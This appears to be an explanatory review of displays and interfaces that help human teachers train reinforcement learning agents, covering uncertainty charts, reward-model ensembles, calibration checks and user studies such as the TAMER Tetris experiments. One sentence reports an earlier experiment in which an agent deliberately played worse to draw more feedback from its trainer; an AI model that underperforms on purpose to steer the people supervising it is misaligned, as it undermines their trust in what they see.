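A display of total variance would send the teacher to the left turn, where there is nothing more to learn. Agents can make the same mistake. In the noisy TV thought experiment, an agent that seeks out whatever it can't predict gets stuck in front of a screen of random noise. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues found a similar problem in experience replay, in which an agent trains repeatedly on stored moments. The usual method favours moments with large prediction errors, but many of those errors are due to chance. The researchers instead favoured moments where reducible uncertainty was high relative to the uncertainty due to chance, and their agents did significantly better than the baselines across 57 Atari games.

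No human teacher took part, but a teacher's attention is at least as scarce as an agent's training time, so a display for teachers should mainly show the reducible part of the agent's uncertainty. The part due to chance still matters to a supervisor deciding whether a gamble is acceptable, and a teacher may want to see it so they can tell the agent to prefer the safe route.

### Doubt about what the teacher wants

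The agent could learn what the unfamiliar corridor is worth by playing more, but not whether the teacher would like it to go there. The reward model has to estimate that preference, and training data alone doesn't fully determine the estimate. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten identically trained reward models that disagreed about the same answers from a language model.

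Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use such disagreement to decide which questions deserve an expensive label. For each prompt, a language model writes 20 candidate answers, and every reward model in an ensemble votes for its favourite. The program then computes the entropy of the votes:

$$VE = -\sum_{j} \hat p_j \ln \hat p_j$$

Here $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for candidate $j$. The vote entropy is 0 if all ten members of an ensemble choose the same answer and 0.69 if they split five to five. The program sends prompts with high vote entropy to the labeller and uses the ensemble to label the rest.

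The program also tries to leave out pairs that are too close to call, by dropping any pair for which the average entropy of the reward models' predictions is above 0.6. If three models put the chance that the labeller prefers the first answer at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average entropy is 0.45, so the program keeps the pair, on which the models disagree. If all three give 0.5, the average is 0.69 and the program drops the pair. But a barely trained reward model may give 0.5 for nearly everything, in which case the filter would also drop pairs that aren't close.

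Singhal and colleagues compared disagreement-based routing with sending the same share of prompts, chosen at random, to the labeller. Disagreement-based routing gave a higher average win rate at every labelling budget tested for both. The filter for close pairs added little. The labeller in all these experiments was another reward model that always answered consistently, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people who misclick or change their minds.

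People may also disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore measures the variance between human ratings separately from the variance between value networks. If half of the teachers want Pac-Man to hunt ghosts and half want him to avoid them, collecting more ratings will give a more precise estimate of the split but won't resolve it, so someone has to clarify the instructions or decide whose preference counts.

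### Bars over time and heatmaps

The simplest drawing is a row of bars under a clip, each showing the agent's uncertainty at one moment. A teacher can see when the uncertainty rises and jump to that point. A tall bar doesn't necessarily mark the mistake, though. A Pac-Man agent's uncertainty may peak when it meets a ghost in a dead end, ten seconds after the turn that put it there.

The bars also need a reference scale. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task, so a value of 24 may be large in one game and small in another. If a program stretches every clip's bars to fill the panel, a clip with disagreements between 1 and 2 looks as alarming as one with disagreements between 30 and 60. A fixed scale for the whole game avoids this, and would matter in live training, as in the Tetris study in the next section.

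A heatmap colours each part of the state space by its uncertainty. On a map of the Pac-Man maze, a teacher could spot a whole neglected corner without watching any clips. But a state also includes the ghosts and pellets, so the program has to average over them or hold them fixed. Suppose the disagreement at a junction is 40 when a ghost is close, which happens on 5% of visits, and 1 otherwise. The average is 2.95, so the junction would look safer than a corridor with a constant disagreement of 5. Cells the agent has never visited need their own colour, because a teacher could mistake a blank cell for one without problems.

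Heatmaps may also make people feel that they know more than they do. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports experiments in which users found a system more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts of the same information. Both displays showed the importance of words rather than uncertainty, and the results don't establish whether the heatmaps made the system seem more predictable or the bar charts made it seem less so.

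### Glyphs on a racetrack

A glyph is a small symbol whose shape and colour encode several numbers. Groß, Klauck and colleagues, in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* (2022), designed three glyphs for a driving task on a grid. The car must reach the goal without hitting a wall. At each step it accelerates by one unit in one of eight directions or keeps its velocity, but the road is slippery, so an acceleration sometimes has no effect.

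The Chosen Action glyph is a raindrop whose tip and colour show the direction of the action with the highest Q-value. It turns into a black circle if the car keeps its velocity. The Q-Glyph shows all nine Q-values, with a ring for keeping the velocity and eight spikes for the accelerations. Spikes point outwards for positive values and inwards for negative ones. Between these two in detail is Directional Aggregation, another raindrop, which combines the nine actions into one arrow:

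$$\vec d = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \omega_i\, \vec a_i$$

Here $\vec a_i$ is the direction of an action and $\omega_i$ is its Q-value, rescaled to between −1 and 1. A long drop means the Q-values favour one direction, so its length gives viewers a rough measure of the policy's certainty.

A short one is harder to interpret. The directions cancel out and the glyph becomes a black circle if all nine actions are equally good, if all nine lead to a crash, or if hard left and hard right are equally attractive and the rest are worth nothing. A certifying engineer would want to tell these cases apart, and only the Q-Glyph allows it.

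Rescaling hides other differences. The rewards ran from −100 to 100, but the networks predicted Q-values below −1,500. By default the program treats everything below −100 as −100, so a value of −120 looks the same as one of −1,500. The alternative setting divides by the largest value, which makes 50 and 100 almost indistinguishable.

To compare policies, the program stacks their glyphs on each square, one layer per policy, without counting votes. The viewer sees a column of one colour where the policies agree and a mixture of colours where they don't. The meaning of a mixture depends on how the policies were trained. If they differ only in the random seed used for training, the mixture is close to ensemble disagreement. If they come from different stages of training, it shows how the policy changed. If they were trained to weigh later rewards differently, they may disagree even with perfect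 knowledge of the track.

Groß and colleagues give an example of two policies trained with different seeds. One policy had found the upper-left goal first and drove there even from squares that were closer to another goal. The other generally drove to the nearest goal but stood still on some squares.

In their user study, 20 people familiar with neural network training answered 84% of the questions about single policies correctly, including questions about where a policy was undecided. With stacks from different stages of training, they recognised 80% of the regions where further training had made the policy worse. When they had to find such regions themselves, 95% of their answers were correct. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that glyphs work better than clips or a plain table. Participants had most trouble reading the stacks, and 55% preferred the simple Chosen Action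 glyph. Teachers without technical training would probably find stacks harder still. Saulières lists five visual toolkits for analysing policies and notes that four are meant for experts who debug agents.

### Fans of possible futures

A program can also simulate several continuations from the same state and draw all their paths in one picture. The viewer can expect much the same result each time if the paths stay close together. If they split into two groups, the viewer can see, for example, that Pac-Man either escapes or dies. An average path might instead run through the wall between the two groups.

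The common alternative is an average line with a shaded band around it, which people often misread. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed forecasts of staffing needs with 95% prediction intervals to hospital shift planners. The planners frequently misinterpreted the bands and became less confident in their decisions.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends drawing individual points or trajectories and leaving out the average, because readers tend to remember the average and forget the rest. A 2015 study by Hullman, Resnick and Adar, cited in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), offers some experimental support. It found that people were better at judging how reliably one quantity exceeds another when they saw hypothetical outcome plots, which show one possible result after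 another, than when they saw error bars. The study used statistical charts, so the result may not carry over to an agent's paths.

A fan with few paths can miss rare outcomes. If the ghost turns away one time in five, there is a 33% chance that none of five simulated futures will show it. A fan also combines the two kinds of uncertainty unless the designer separates them. Repeated runs of one policy in an accurate simulator differ only because of chance. To show missing knowledge, the program would have to draw futures predicted by different members of an ensemble, preferably in a different colour.

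### Links between clips that the reward model can't rank

A designer can show a reward model's uncertainty by placing clips on a screen and drawing a line between any two whose ranking is uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, gives a rule for identifying these pairs. Each clip gets an interval, the ensemble's average reward plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The ranking of two clips counts as confident only if their intervals don't overlap.

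Suppose clip A has a reward of 2.0 ± 0.4, clip B 1.0 ± 0.3 and clip C 1.5 ± 0.4. The program would link A to C and C to B, but not A to B. A teacher can see immediately that C is the clip to ask about. Kompatscher and colleagues' interface for comparing groups also uses lines to suggest comparisons.

A link means only that the order of two clips is unresolved, but viewers may take it to mean that the clips are similar. The number of links also depends on the multiple the designer chose. Doubling that multiple would link A to B without any change in the model's estimates. With 100 clips there are 4,950 pairs, so a poorly trained model could cover the screen in lines.

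Some links are false. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between rewards, so two reward models' scores can differ by a constant and still give identical predictions. If one model gives A 7 and C 6, and the other gives them 2 and 1, each clip's standard deviation is about 3.5. The intervals overlap heavily, so the clips would be linked even though both models score A one point higher. *RewardUQ* describes a training penalty that prevents this by keeping rewards centred around zero. A program can also measure the spread of the difference between two rewards, as Singhal and colleagues do when they choose pairs for the labeller. In this example that spread is zero, so A and C would not be linked.

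### Does 90% mean 90%?

Anyone can check a displayed confidence percentage against how often the agent succeeds. If the display shows 90%, the agent should succeed in about nine out of ten such cases. Confidence that matches the success rate is called calibrated. The percentage has to refer to a definite event, such as surviving the next 20 moves. The 60% chance that Pac-Man turns left is the probability of a choice, so displaying it as confidence would misreport how likely the agent is to succeed.

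To check calibration, a program records the displayed confidence at many moments and whether the agent then succeeded. It groups moments with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate.

| Displayed confidence | Moments | Successes | Success rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |

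The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} \approx \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

The error here is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12. Most of it comes from the 90% group, where the agent is overconfident and a teacher is least likely to look. The difference in the 50% group may be due to chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 50% would succeed at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. Until the agent improves, the designer could display 70% in place of 90%.

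A display can have a low error without being useful. The agent succeeded 68 times in 100, so a display that always showed 68% would have an error of zero, but the teacher couldn't use it to tell risky moments from safe ones. Errors can also cancel out in an average, for example if the agent is overconfident near ghosts and underconfident elsewhere. A designer should therefore check important situations separately, and check them again after further training.

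The same test works for reward models, where success means predicting the teacher's choice. *RewardUQ* applied it to several methods, using preferences between language models' answers, and found errors below 0.1 in the two models it examined closely. The smaller model gave probabilities near 50% more often and was slightly overconfident when its probabilities were further from 50%. No method was best in every case, and starting from a model already tuned to predict preferences often mattered more than the choice of method. The study did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better-trained models.

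*RewardUQ* also checks the upper and lower limits of the predicted probabilities, but its measure penalises a limit only if the true rate falls outside it. An interval from 0% to 100% would never be penalised, so *RewardUQ* uses a separate score to reward models that are both confident and correct.

Designers often correct inaccurate intervals by multiplying them all by one number. *CLEAR* (2025) shows why this can fail when an interval combines missing knowledge with chance. Suppose a program shows half the true spread for the dash past the ghost, where most of the uncertainty comes from chance, and twice the true spread for the unfamiliar corridor, where most of it comes from missing knowledge. Doubling every interval corrects the one for the dash but makes the one for the corridor four times too wide. The two kinds of uncertainty need separate corrections, which are possible only if the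 program measures them separately.

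## How teachers respond when they see the agent's uncertainty

An uncertainty display is supposed to help teachers give feedback where the agent needs it most, but this depends on how they react to signs of uncertainty, such as a tall bar on a chart or a robot's hesitation. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* with people who were training an agent to play Tetris. People who saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty gave almost five times as much feedback, but the agents they trained did not measurably improve.

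### Training by approval alone

In Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall onto a board 10 squares wide and 20 high. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. The agent in this study chose where each piece would land, and its trainers used TAMER, a method by Knox and Stone in which an agent learns only from a person's approval and disapproval. It works as follows:

1. For every possible placement $a$ of the piece on the current board $s$, the program predicts the reward the trainer would give, $\hat H(s,a)$. It bases the prediction on how the placement would change 46 features of the board, such as the column heights and the number of holes.
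2. The agent picks the placement with the highest predicted reward.
3. The trainer can press one button for +1 or another for −1, several times for emphasis, or do nothing.
4. The program credits the presses to the latest placement and adjusts $\hat H$ to bring its prediction closer to the reward it received.

Suppose the agent predicts a reward of 0.4 for a placement on the left and 0.1 for one on the right. It goes left and the trainer presses −1. If each correction moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the trainer's answer, the value for left falls to 0.26. After two more such corrections it is about 0.02, and the agent would go right if the value for right were still 0.1.

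Unlike Q-learning, TAMER doesn't add up future rewards. The trainer should already have considered the consequences, so a placement that will cause trouble later should earn disapproval immediately. The agent therefore depends heavily on the quality of each press. It learns nothing from a placement if the trainer has no opinion and doesn't press, but a careless press trains it in the same way as a considered one.

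### A bar that falls whatever the trainer presses

Li and colleagues measured uncertainty by distance from earlier feedback, using the three nearest boards that had received any:

$$U(s) = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.30\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance to the nearest board with feedback, calculated from the features, and $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the distances to the next two. If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is 1.1 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.2. Once the trainer presses a button, the current board counts as one with feedback, so the three distances become 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty drops to 0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

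The drop is the same whether the trainer pressed +1 or −1, and whether the judgement was right or wrong. Li and colleagues chose this measure because they expected it to draw as much feedback as possible, and left better measures for later work.

The chart above the game showed a pink bar for the current uncertainty and dark blue bars for earlier placements. Its vertical axis had only the labels "high" and "low", so that trainers would compare bars instead of reading exact values. The scale started with a fixed maximum, which increased when a bar exceeded it. Trainers could therefore see the bar shrink soon after they pressed a button. The learning program didn't use the uncertainty values, so the chart could affect the agent only by changing what the trainers did.

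A second group saw a similar chart of performance, with a bar for each game showing how many lines the agent had cleared. A control group saw neither chart. The researchers recruited 70 people online and analysed 51, after removing those who never started or who came back under the wrong ID. Participants could train their agent as often as they liked for seven days.

### More feedback, but no better agents

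The increases in this table are relative to the control group. To get the final scores, the researchers let each trained agent play 20 games without further feedback.

| | Control | Uncertainty chart | Performance chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Time spent training | baseline | 128% more | 220% more |
| Pieces placed in training | baseline | 274% more | 565% more |
| Button presses | baseline | 390% more | 165% more |
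| Lines cleared per game afterwards | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |

Both charts significantly increased the number of button presses (p = 0.016 for uncertainty and 0.034 for performance), partly because people trained the agent for longer. Dividing average presses by average pieces suggests that people with the uncertainty chart pressed about 30% more often per piece than the control group, while those with the performance chart pressed about 60% less often. The uncertainty chart seems to have encouraged people to press more often, while the performance chart seems to have kept them watching for longer.

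The differences in lines cleared are much less certain. Compared with the control group, the p-value was 0.24 for the uncertainty chart and 0.267 for the performance chart. These come from one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in one direction only. Allowing for a difference in either direction would roughly double both values, so even if the charts had no effect, gaps this large would turn up about half the time. Working backwards from the p-value of 0.24 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1,100 fewer lines than the control group to about 500 more. (The t-values printed in the paper are no help in checking this, because they match the thresholds for significance. With 30 degrees of freedom the one-tailed threshold is 1.70, which is exactly the value printed beside p = 0.267.)

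Li and colleagues point out that the agents in the uncertainty group did worse throughout training, not just at the end. But these are repeated measurements of the same agents, and an agent whose trainer had stopped kept its last score for the rest of the comparison, so a few weak agents could have lowered the whole curve.

The experiment is good evidence that the uncertainty chart increases feedback. It also gives reason to doubt that more feedback will produce a better agent, since nearly five times as many presses brought no detectable gain. It doesn't establish that the uncertainty chart made the agents worse or that the performance chart made them better, although Li and colleagues write as if it established both. A performance chart needs a score to display, so it can't be used for many of the tasks that need human teachers.

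### Working on the number on the screen

Li and colleagues explain the result with a saying from research on organisations, "you get what you measure". People who see a number try to improve it and pay less attention to other goals. Trainers who saw the number of lines cleared would then try to increase it, and trainers who saw bars showing uncertainty would try to shrink them.

To test this, the researchers looked at which boards teachers had given feedback on. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that account for most of the variation between boards. The first combination mostly reflected stack height and the number of holes, and accounted for 45% of the variation. The second accounted for about 9% and separated stacks with a hump in the middle from stacks with a dip there.

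After the first 600 pieces, trainers with the performance chart gave most of their feedback on boards near the middle of the second scale. Trainers with the uncertainty chart gave feedback on a much wider range of boards, including many with a hump. Some of them gave more focused feedback, and they had better agents.

This fits the explanation, but a conscientious trainer who used the chart as intended would also give feedback on a wide range of boards, because unfamiliar boards produce tall bars. Li and colleagues' intuition is that feedback on humped stacks would not benefit learning, but they didn't test this. The plots can also exaggerate the spread, because a group that gives more feedback has more coloured points. The amount of feedback can't fully explain the spread, though, since the performance group gave more feedback than the control group and still concentrated on similar boards.

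Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Knox and colleagues in which the agent deliberately made worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback became sparse. Trainers gave this agent more feedback than one that always made its best move, but agents trained this way again performed worse.

### A simulated trainer who presses at random

Two years later, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) re-examined the same 51 trainers in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*. They divided the first 600 pieces into blocks of 100 and found that the three groups gave feedback on similar boards for the first 300. After that, the uncertainty group began to differ, while the agents were still improving. The chart therefore seems to have changed people's behaviour while their feedback still mattered.

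The researchers then simulated a distracted trainer. They assumed the trainer would judge normally when a placement looked good or bad, but would sometimes press a random button when it looked neutral, to shrink the bar. To the control group's real feedback, they added random presses on some placements that had received none. For example, if a trainer had responded to 40 of 100 placements, a 25% chance of a random press would add feedback to about 15 of the other 60. The researchers tried several probabilities, repeated the process ten times for each trainer, and trained new agents on the altered feedback.

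With a probability of 25%, the simulated agents closely matched the real uncertainty group in average uncertainty and number of lines cleared. After the first 400 pieces, however, a probability of 50% fitted the group's uncertainty better, which may mean that people became more distracted once the agent stopped improving.

The simulation makes it plausible that careless presses lowered the score, since a moderate number would be enough. But the researchers chose the probability of a random press that best fitted the drop, and the drop may itself be due to chance. They had no direct evidence that anyone pressed at random. Asking trainers to explain some of their presses, or showing them the same board twice, would have been a better test.

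In the follow-up, Li and colleagues also reported that trainers in the uncertainty group who scored higher on an empathy test tended to have worse agents (correlation −0.73, p = 0.004). The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought empathetic people would train for longer. Empathy had no significant correlation with the amount of feedback in this group. Only 38 of the 51 trainers completed the questionnaire, and judging by the p-value, about 13 of them had seen the uncertainty chart. The researchers also tested 24 correlations, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

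Their advice to designers doesn't depend on this correlation. They write that more feedback helps only if trainers don't feel forced to respond when they have no strong opinion. An interface could include a "no opinion" button that marks the board as seen without training the agent, so trainers wouldn't have to invent an opinion when they see a tall bar.

### A glance before acting

Some researchers have looked for more natural signals than a chart. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) use "transparency" to mean the ways a learner communicates its internal state. They recommend gestures, gaze and hesitation because people already understand them from teaching children.

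Thomaz (2006), in a doctoral thesis also called *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, tested gaze in Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which a character called Sophie learns to bake a cake. Players reward or punish Sophie by dragging the mouse up or down. In the first experiment, 15 of 18 players rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Thomaz took these rewards as suggestions about what to do next, and added a separate way to give guidance, which let players right-click an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. Ordinary players trained Sophie more efficiently when they had this option.

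In another version, Sophie looked at objects it might use before choosing an action. The more actions it was choosing between, the more uncertain it counted as being. Compared with players who saw no gaze, those who did gave less guidance when uncertainty was low and more when it was high. Players therefore saved their help for moments when the character had more options to choose from. (The thesis counts three or fewer options as low uncertainty and three or more as high, so moments with exactly three fall into both groups.)

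It is less clear whether the gaze made Sophie learn faster. Thomaz writes that transparency improves people's instruction, which in turn improves the agent's learning. But Li and colleagues, discussing the published version of this work in 2015, report that the gaze reduced redundant guidance without further improving the agent's learning. The MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, attributes faster learning to a design that takes advantage of several human habits, so it doesn't isolate the effect of gaze. Reducing redundant guidance is still worthwhile because it saves the teacher effort, even if the agent learns no better.

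Sophie's gaze probably improved the timing of feedback because it gave players something specific to respond to. When she looked from the bowl to the tray, a player could resolve her uncertainty by clicking one of them. In Tetris, a tall bar showed only that the board was unfamiliar, and any press would shrink it. Sophie's players also had no on-screen number to improve.

### Questions that people misread

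A robot can also ask for the example it needs. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, tried this with Simon, a humanoid robot with coloured lights in its ears. People taught it to recognise four types of arrangement of two paper shapes, including a "snowman" with a small circle above a large one. The 24 shapes varied in colour and size and could form 552 arrangements.

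Simon's program kept a list of all the rules that fitted the examples so far. Suppose it has to learn the word "red" from single shapes, and the first example is a small red circle. Seven rules fit, such as "red", "small", "circle" and "small and red". If the teacher then says that a small green circle is not an example, the three rules that don't require red drop out, leaving four. If the teacher accepts a large red circle, only "red" and "red circle" remain, and accepting a small red square leaves only "red". The program looked for examples that would split the remaining rules as evenly as possible, because either answer would then eliminate many of them.

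Simon couldn't speak, so it used gestures to ask for these examples. It pointed at the shape to replace, looked at a group of shapes on the table and lit its ears in the colour it wanted. When someone tested Simon and the remaining rules gave different answers, it shrugged. The researchers told participants that the robot might try to communicate, but not what the gestures meant.

Seven people taught Simon with these gestures and two taught it without them. Only two of the seven understood the questions. Others thought, for example, that red ears meant the robot was angry.

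| Participants | Number | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the gestures | 2 | 94% | 20 minutes |
| Saw no gestures | 2 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Misread the gestures | 5 | 71% | 32 minutes |

Chao and colleagues make clear that none of these differences is statistically significant. The table also groups people by whether they understood the gestures, and those who did may simply have been better teachers. A fairer comparison combines all seven people who saw gestures. They averaged about 77% accuracy in 29 minutes, no better than the two people who saw none.

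The five who misread the gestures could tell that Simon needed more examples, but not which ones. After a shrug they tended to offer another example more or less at random, and about 30% of their demonstrations taught the program nothing new, compared with 16% for the two people who saw no gestures. Chao and colleagues suspect that those two worked through the possibilities systematically because they knew they had to keep track themselves, whereas the others assumed the robot was doing it. An unclear signal may therefore be worse than none, because teachers may stop following their own plan without getting a better one. As in the Tetris study, people responded to a general sign of doubt with more feedback, which wasn't necessarily useful.

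One of the two people who understood the robot Simon's gestures followed every suggestion and taught all four arrangements perfectly, but became suspicious when the questions stopped, and added examples that Simon didn't need. The other didn't notice the questions until the third arrangement. He thought Simon's strategy was inefficient and wanted to "disobey" it, though he sometimes gave in out of "pity". The people who saw no gestures wished that Simon would ask questions or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

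In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) compared a robot that asks at every turn with one that asks only under certain conditions and one that asks only when the teacher invites it to. According to *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, these user studies found constant questions undesirable, and Cakmak and colleagues proposed letting the teacher decide when the robot should ask. But a teacher who wrongly believes the robot has learned the task may never invite a question. In the Simon study, most people's estimates of what the robot had learned were unrelated to what it had actually learned.

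Signals can also help teachers recover from their own errors. *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Cakmak, 2009) reports that transparency mitigated errors when people taught the robot Junior about objects and what it could do with them.

### Displays of where a skill fails

People who teach a robot by demonstration, for example by guiding its arm, can easily overlook situations they haven't demonstrated. They can also give ambiguous demonstrations, such as passing an obstacle on the left one time and on the right the next. A program can measure both problems and mark them on a picture of the workspace. Guidance based on such measures helped novice teachers in two experiments.

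Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup from any of 25 squares on a table. After each demonstration, the program simulates an attempt from every square and colours the successful ones green. Three demonstrations close to the robot might turn nine squares green. If a fourth from the same area adds only one more green square, the teacher can see that the next demonstration should start in the far corner.

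This map has an advantage over the Tetris chart. A square turns green only if the robot can pick up the cup from there, so a careless demonstration wouldn't improve the map unless it happened to work. With the Tetris measure, any demonstration from a square would make that square look more certain, even if the person had dropped the cup. But the map requires a test of success, which is easy to write for picking up a cup and much harder for a task such as driving considerately.

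Without such a test, a designer could make the bar depend on how well the program predicts the teacher's next answers. If TAMER predicted +0.8 for a placement and the trainer pressed −1, the error would be 1.8 and the bar would stay tall. Random presses would keep producing such errors, and the bar would fall only as the program learned to predict the trainer. People could still shrink the bar by pressing whatever they thought the program expected, so the display would need testing with real trainers.

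### What people infer from behaviour alone

Teachers form ideas about a learner even without a display, and they interpret any signal through those ideas. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied these ideas in *Can You See How I Learn?* by letting people watch an agent learn without being able to influence it. In most earlier studies, participants taught the agent while watching it, so their expectations about their own feedback could affect what they saw.

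The researchers first interviewed nine people, who watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake and described what they thought was happening. Those who watched the videos in short pieces made about three times as many statements as those who watched them whole. The statements fell into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

In the main study, 34 people watched two simulated robots. One learned to clean a room without breaking vases, and the other learned to push a box of medication across a table. For each robot, participants saw clips from the beginning, middle and end of training. After each clip they estimated how much the robot had learned and answered questions about the four themes, giving 816 answers.

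On average, people followed the robots' progress well. They rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner at first and the pushing robot as faster later, which matched the robots' rewards. This is more encouraging than the result for the modelled teachers in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, who overestimated a robot that gave no sign of what it had learned. But Hilpert and colleagues condensed each robot's whole training into a video of 94 or 192 seconds, which made improvement much easier to see than it would be in live teaching. People may also expect any learner to be better in the last clip than in the first.

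Participants' explanations of the agent were less reliable than their estimates of its progress. One person in the interviews thought the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward didn't include safety. In the main study, someone believed the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants and worked through them from right to left, but the robot used simple Q-learning, which only updates a table of values. Participants mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning in just eight cases, even though they had read an introduction to the subject.

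The questions encouraged some of this. People asked what goals a robot has will probably name one, so the main study can't show that people would think in these four themes unprompted. Hilpert and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by replacing the human-like figure from the interviews with plain robots and dropping a question about the agent's "brain", but participants still described the robots in human terms.

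Hilpert and colleagues suggest that interfaces should correct the most likely misunderstandings, for example by showing whether an agent is repeating what worked before or choosing an action for its expected outcome. They haven't tested such an interface. This kind of correction could matter a lot for a method like TAMER, in which the agent doesn't plan ahead. A trainer who thinks the agent is leaving a gap for a later piece may let a bad placement pass instead of pressing the −1 button, which would have taught the agent to avoid the gap.

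## Laying out many behaviours so that one judgement covers a group

The Tetris trainers judged one placement at a time, and the contractors who taught the Atari agents compared two clips at a time. Early in training, many clips show nearly the same thing, such as a simulated robot falling over. If a display puts similar behaviours next to each other, a teacher can judge twenty falls at once. The gain depends on whether the whole group deserves the same judgement, and on how much a reward model can learn from many labels given with one click.

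### Measuring how far apart two clips are

To group similar clips, a program needs a measure of the distance between clips. A clip of a simulated robot is a series of states, each with perhaps 20 numbers for joint angles and positions. Comparing two clips moment by moment works badly if the same movement starts earlier in one. Suppose a hopping robot's height is 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 in clip A and 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 in clip B. The hop is the same, but the absolute differences add up to 4.

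Dynamic time warping solves this by letting one moment in a clip match several moments in the other, as long as the order stays the same. It finds the cheapest way to match them by filling in a table:

$$D(i,j) = d(x_i, y_j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

Here $d(x_i, y_j)$ is the difference between moment $i$ of one clip and moment $j$ of the other, and $D(i,j)$ is the smallest total difference from matching everything up to those two moments. The distance between A and B is now 0, because the two zeros at the start of A can both match the single zero at the start of B, and the one at the end of A can match both at the end of B. The method also works for clips of different lengths.

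Ignoring timing can hide differences the teacher cares about. A clip with heights 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 shows the hop at half the speed, but its distance from B is also 0. If the teacher wants a faster robot, the slow and fast hops should be in different groups. Adding the robot's speed to each state would separate them.

### Flattening a robot's movements onto a screen

A screen has two dimensions, so a map of robot behaviour has to leave out most of the information. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Li and colleagues used to compare Tetris boards, keeps the two combinations of features that vary most. If a set of clips varies a lot in distance covered and height reached, but only a little in how far the robot tilts, a PCA map would mostly show distance and height. A clip of a robot hopping upright could then appear at the same point as a clip of one that travels just as far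 and as high while tipping over.

Another method, t-SNE, tries to keep each clip's nearest neighbours close to it. It first gives every other clip $j$ a share of clip $i$'s attention, which falls quickly with the distance $d_{ij}$ between them:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

If $\sigma_i$ is 1 and the neighbours are at distances 1 and 2, their shares are 0.82 and 0.18. The program then scatters the clips on the screen, computes shares in a similar way from their positions there, and gradually moves the clips until the two sets of shares match as well as possible.

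In this example, clips at distances 10 and 20 would both get a share of practically zero, so the method does little to place the second one further away. The gaps between clusters on a t-SNE map are therefore a poor guide to how different the clusters are. Cluster sizes can mislead too. The program chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each clip so that every clip has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting known as perplexity. This spreads out crowded regions and shrinks sparse ones, so twenty almost identical falls can take up as much room as twenty very different attempts at walking. The map can also change between runs because the starting positions are usually random.

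### Groups within groups

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering builds a tree of groups. Each clip starts as its own group, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left. Suppose five clips show a robot moving 1, 2, 6, 7 and 15 metres, and the distance between two groups is the average distance between their members. The program merges 1 with 2 and 6 with 7, each at a distance of 1. It then merges the two pairs at a distance of 5 and adds the 15-metre clip at a distance of 11. A teacher can work with the small groups or the large ones without drawing any boundaries.

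The tree can make boundaries look sharper than they are. A clip of 4 metres would be equally far from both pairs, but the program would still have to put it with one of them, and it can't undo a merge. Two clips can also sit side by side in the drawing even though their groups join only at the top of the tree.

Kompatscher and colleagues compared these methods in ten cases where the true reward was known. They measured how much that reward varied within each cluster, since a teacher can judge a cluster with one answer only if its clips deserve similar ratings. Rewards varied significantly less in clusters taken from the tree than in clusters that an algorithm found on a PCA map (p = 0.0001) or a t-SNE map (p = 0.0016). This supports their choice of a tree, although it doesn't show how well people would have picked out groups on the maps by eye. (Shi later described their interface as using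 t-SNE, but the original paper describes clustering the full data directly.)

### Maps for people who debug agents

Researchers first used pictures of this kind to inspect agents, and only later to collect feedback. *Graying the black box* (2016) contains an early t-SNE map of a game agent's states. Such maps often arrange states by the activations inside the agent's network instead of the pixels on the screen. Two states that look different can then appear close together because the agent expects similar rewards from them. This helps an analyst who wants to know which states the agent treats as alike, but a teacher may want to rate those states differently.

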